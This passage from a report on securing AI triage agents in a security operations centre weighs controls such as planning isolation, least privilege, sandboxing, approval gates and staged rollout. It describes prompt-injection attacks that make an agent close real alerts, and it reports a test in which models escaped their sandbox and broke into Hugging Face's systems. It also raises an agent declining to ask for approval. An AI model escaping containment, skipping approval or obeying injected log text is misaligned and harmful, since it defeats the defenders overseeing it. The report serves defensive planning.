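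Most of the lost usefulness came from having to plan before seeing any data. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that even an ordinary error, such as a missing software component, can break a fixed plan. Letting the agent revise its plan would help, but would also let untrusted data influence it again. The design therefore probably suits triage, which repeats similar checks, better than an open-ended investigation.

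A more serious limit for a SOC is that untrusted data can still affect which of the planned steps runs. A triage program would probably close an alert if the model reading it classified it as harmless, and escalate it otherwise. Text that causes the model to misclassify the alert would therefore get it closed without breaking any rule. CaMeL could greatly reduce the risk of hijacked commands but do almost nothing about the firm's other main threat, that a real attack is dismissed as harmless.

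### Limits on access and execution

Least privilege limits what an attacker gains when the earlier controls fail. In their joint guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The example firm could give one account permission to search the SIEM and another permission to isolate laptops, with neither able to change its own rights. The agencies also recommend a fresh permission check for every request, and credentials that expire when a job ends, so that a stolen token would be useful for minutes instead of months.

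The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal that no agent should have all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A SOC agent needs the first two, so the firm would have to remove the third, but analysts often want to look up suspicious web addresses. One developer's safeguard blocks agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already in a public index, but an attacker's new server is unlikely to be in one. The firm could instead check addresses against a downloaded list, which would stop data from leaving through these lookups but would miss the newest servers.

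Neither measure prevents a false report, as Nakajima found after restricting his forensic agent's role.

If the agent must open files or run code, it should do so in an isolated environment with no route to other machines, and the firm should discard that environment after each case to limit the spread of any hostile program. Checking commands before they run can also help. *LogJack* found that dangerous commands often contain recognisable patterns, though a new or disguised one might not.

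The agent itself can also break out of isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence agency, described a test in which OpenAI's models escaped their intended environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the internet and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards and was measuring the models' maximum ability, so a SOC agent is much less likely to try this. But a firm can't assume that a sandbox that contains ordinary malware will also contain a capable model.

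### Limits on containment, and human approval

The next controls apply when the tool is about to change something. In its guide to AI in cyber defence, the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to let AI act alone only when the action is narrow, preapproved and reversible. The example firm might allow its tool to isolate up to five ordinary laptops an hour, but never a server. If the tool then mistook a document from the IT department for an attack, it would isolate five laptops in the first hour instead of 500.

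The firm would also need a stricter threshold for isolating machines than for flagging alerts. The tool flags about ten alerts an hour, four-fifths of them false, so with the same threshold for both it would keep reaching its limit of five isolations. An attacker could also use up the limit by provoking five false isolations before moving to a sixth machine. When the tool reaches the limit, the software should therefore call an analyst, who can isolate more machines.

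A person should approve any more disruptive action, such as isolating a login server. The six agencies say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision could decide not to ask. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs. For moderate risks, they suggest requiring several agents to agree, although agents that use the same model may all be misled by the same false log entry.

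Approval works best when requests are rare and the analyst can see the original record. It reduces wrongful isolation and stops some hijacked commands, but it doesn't cover alerts that the tool closes without approval. The firm could check a random sample of these closed alerts. Checking 100 a day, at five minutes each, would take one analyst a full shift and would normally find a missed attack only about once every 39 days. If unlabelled log text were hiding attacks at the 68% rate from the log study, the analyst would find one about every three days. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect widespread suppression, but it is unlikely to catch individual mistakes.

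The firm could also plant 20 recorded attacks a day in the queue. A tool that detects 95% of attacks should miss about one a day. If it began to miss four, analysts would know within days that an update or a poisoned lesson might have damaged it.

### Separate records and a way to work without the tool

The software around the model should record every prompt, search result, tool call and approval, along with the model version, and send these records to a system that the agent can't change. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to logs, and comparing an agent's account of its work with independent system records. Investigators could then tell whether an analyst, the agent or a thief had isolated a server. But records don't prevent harm, and they create another store of sensitive data. They also preserve the attacker's text, which could mislead any other model that reads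 it.

The last control is a plan for working with the tool switched off. GAO's policy options include a "deterministic" fallback, meaning rule-based tools or manual procedures with predictable results. The three analysts who handle flagged alerts at the example firm could check only 288 of 10,000 by hand, so they would need simple rules for choosing which ones, such as putting login servers first. They would also need playbooks for common kinds of containment. A regular day without the tool would test these arrangements and give the analysts practice, but most alerts would still go unchecked.

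A safe stop is harder to define in a SOC than in most offices. The agencies advise that an uncertain agent should stop and escalate to a person, which for an alert means leaving it open. But during a suspected intrusion at night, with nobody on duty, waiting could be more dangerous than acting.

### Deploying in stages

The six agencies recommend gradually giving agents more access and independence, and taking them away after failures. They don't set numerical pass marks, but the example firm could use the ones in this table, which are assumptions based on its earlier figures.

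| Stage | What the tool does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen | Labels alerts while analysts work without seeing its answers | It misses no more than 5% of confirmed real alerts and flags no more than 2% of harmless ones |
| Read-only | Shows analysts its labels, summaries and evidence | Analysts with the tool miss no more attacks than analysts without it, and 300 attempts to hijack a test copy all fail |
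| Reversible actions | Isolates ordinary laptops, up to five an hour | It wrongly isolates no more than one laptop a week, and staff reconnect each within 30 minutes |

The first stage hides the tool's answers from the analysts, who might otherwise copy them and bias the comparison. If the analysts read half of all alerts, they would see about 700 real ones in four weeks. That is enough to measure a sensitivity of 95% to within about two percentage points, provided the alerts are independent. In practice one intrusion raises several alerts, so the firm should run the test for longer. It should also add recorded attacks with known answers, because otherwise it would never learn about attacks that both the tool and the analysts missed.

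In the second stage, the firm can plant some wrong summaries and measure how many the analysts catch. It should use recorded alerts, so that the test doesn't cause anyone to overlook a real intrusion. This would measure automation bias in its own team, which the published studies of security analysts have not done. The 300 hijack attempts needed to show that the success rate is below about 1% should be run on a copy of the tool with the permissions planned for the third stage.

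One wrong isolation a week would cost about $26,000 a year if each costs $500, as assumed earlier. The firm can compare that with the losses that faster containment prevents.

If an AI tool wrongly closes an alert, an intruder may go undetected for weeks, because analysts can easily reopen an alert but won't do so without a reason to doubt the closure. The firm should therefore treat automatic closing as riskier than isolating a laptop. It could start with one well-understood kind of alert and keep checking a sample of the closed alerts.

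Some organisations may decide to stop at the second stage, as Gupta and Mittal's teams did under a rule that American Banker reports as "no gate, no action". Those that go further should return to the first stage whenever the vendor changes the model.

### NIST's overlays and the agencies' guidance

NIST is preparing more detailed instructions, called control overlays, for securing AI systems. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists security controls for all kinds of computer systems, and an overlay adapts them to one kind. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance.

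The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It became COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and developers. The example firm would need the predictive AI overlay for its malware detector and the single-agent overlay for its triage agent.

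So far NIST has published only an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. The project page, last updated in October, lists no draft for agents. For now, a firm deploying an agent has to adapt SP 800-53 on its own, using the agencies' more general advice.

The six agencies don't call for a ban, but they want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. The Australian Signals Directorate, one of the six, encourages organisations to keep adopting AI and judges that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It wants organisations to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy only as confidence grows.

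US agencies have since published advice on what to do when an agent misbehaves. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including securing the monitoring software and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

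Its definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, which would exclude a hijacked command. In the first hour, however, the example firm might not know whether an attacker had misled its agent or the agent had exceeded its task unprompted, so it should write one response plan for both.

GAO gives US policymakers the stricter option of restricting autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it is certified. This is one of 16 options, not a recommendation. GAO also reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing generative AI's defensive abilities, so it is unclear what certifiers would test.

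### AI Now's argument against agents

The AI Now Institute, whose researchers carried out the Friendly Fire attack, advises against using AI agents in cyber defence at all. Its argument has three premises:

1. **Models cannot separate untrusted data from safe instructions.** AI Now considers this a limitation of their architecture, which developers can't correct by improving the model.
2. **Restrictions do not cure the problem.** Limiting an agent's autonomy may leave attackers fewer openings, but AI Now expects deployers to struggle to remove a weakness that comes from the model's design.
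3. **Human oversight is not enough.** People working under time pressure may trust the agent too much or tire of its requests, and then approve harmful actions.

The institute concludes against using agents that run commands, and also against using agents that read untrusted data and inform security decisions. This would rule out a read-only triage agent, even if its every action needed approval.

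### The case for limited use

Supporters of limited use point to the speed of attackers who use AI. CISA's alert of 1 December 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, describes attack software that uses AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. By November, the agency had responded to many incidents involving such software at US government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers used familiar methods, but faster and against more targets. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the US think tank CSIS, argues that advanced models have left little time to repair weaknesses in US defences.

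Faster attacks are a good reason to automate some defences, but they don't show that a language model should control those defences. CISA recommends prompt security updates, stronger logins, divided networks and preapproved containment, but doesn't list deploying AI agents among its actions. An ordinary playbook can isolate a laptop as quickly as an agent can, though an agent might be better at deciding which of 10,000 alerts should start the playbook.

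The other argument is that SOCs without AI miss attacks too. If the example firm left a random half of its alerts unread, it would miss at least 25 real ones a day, compared with 2.5 with the tool. Even if every real alert carried injected text, the tool would miss fewer than 25 unless the text hid more than about 47% of the real alerts it would otherwise have flagged. In the log study, false claims of authority hid 15% with labelled fields and 68% without, so the controls could determine whether the tool was better than no tool.

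The figure of 25 is the weak point in this comparison because it assumes that the team picks alerts at random. Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how many attacks an unaided SOC misses.

### How well the premises hold

The evidence supports AI Now's first premise, if "cannot" means "cannot reliably". *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested injection attacks on 19 models that worked through a command line. Every model was vulnerable to some of the attacks, with success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%. Warnings in the prompt cut the rate on a set of especially effective attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. Some newer models have resisted every attack in a fixed set, but a skilled attacker still got hostile code to run through one of them.

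The second premise is only partly right. Restrictions can prevent many harmful actions even when the attacker misleads the model. None of the 4,745 attacks on multi-CaMeL succeeded, and Nakajima's restricted role stopped the misuse of tools. Neither solves the problem completely, but neither do malware detectors or firewalls, which organisations use anyway. The premise is much stronger for false verdicts. No control described here reliably stops a model from treating plausible but false information in a log as true, and in a SOC that can be enough to hide an intrusion.

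The third premise holds for an analyst who has to approve 1,000 decisions in a shift. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop these models, also worries that clicking through approvals creates an illusion of oversight. There is much less evidence that oversight fails when an analyst sees a few requests a day, has time to check them and can open the original records. AI Now limits its claim to fast-paced or time-constrained work. Many SOCs work under those conditions, but a firm can change them by requiring fewer approvals.

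Even if all three premises were true, it would follow only that agents are dangerous. Whether a SOC is safer without them depends on what the organisation would do instead. An organisation with enough analysts to read every serious alert would lose little by following AI Now's advice, but one that leaves half its alerts unread has more to gain from an AI tool, and can get most of that benefit from a read-only tool that cannot run commands.
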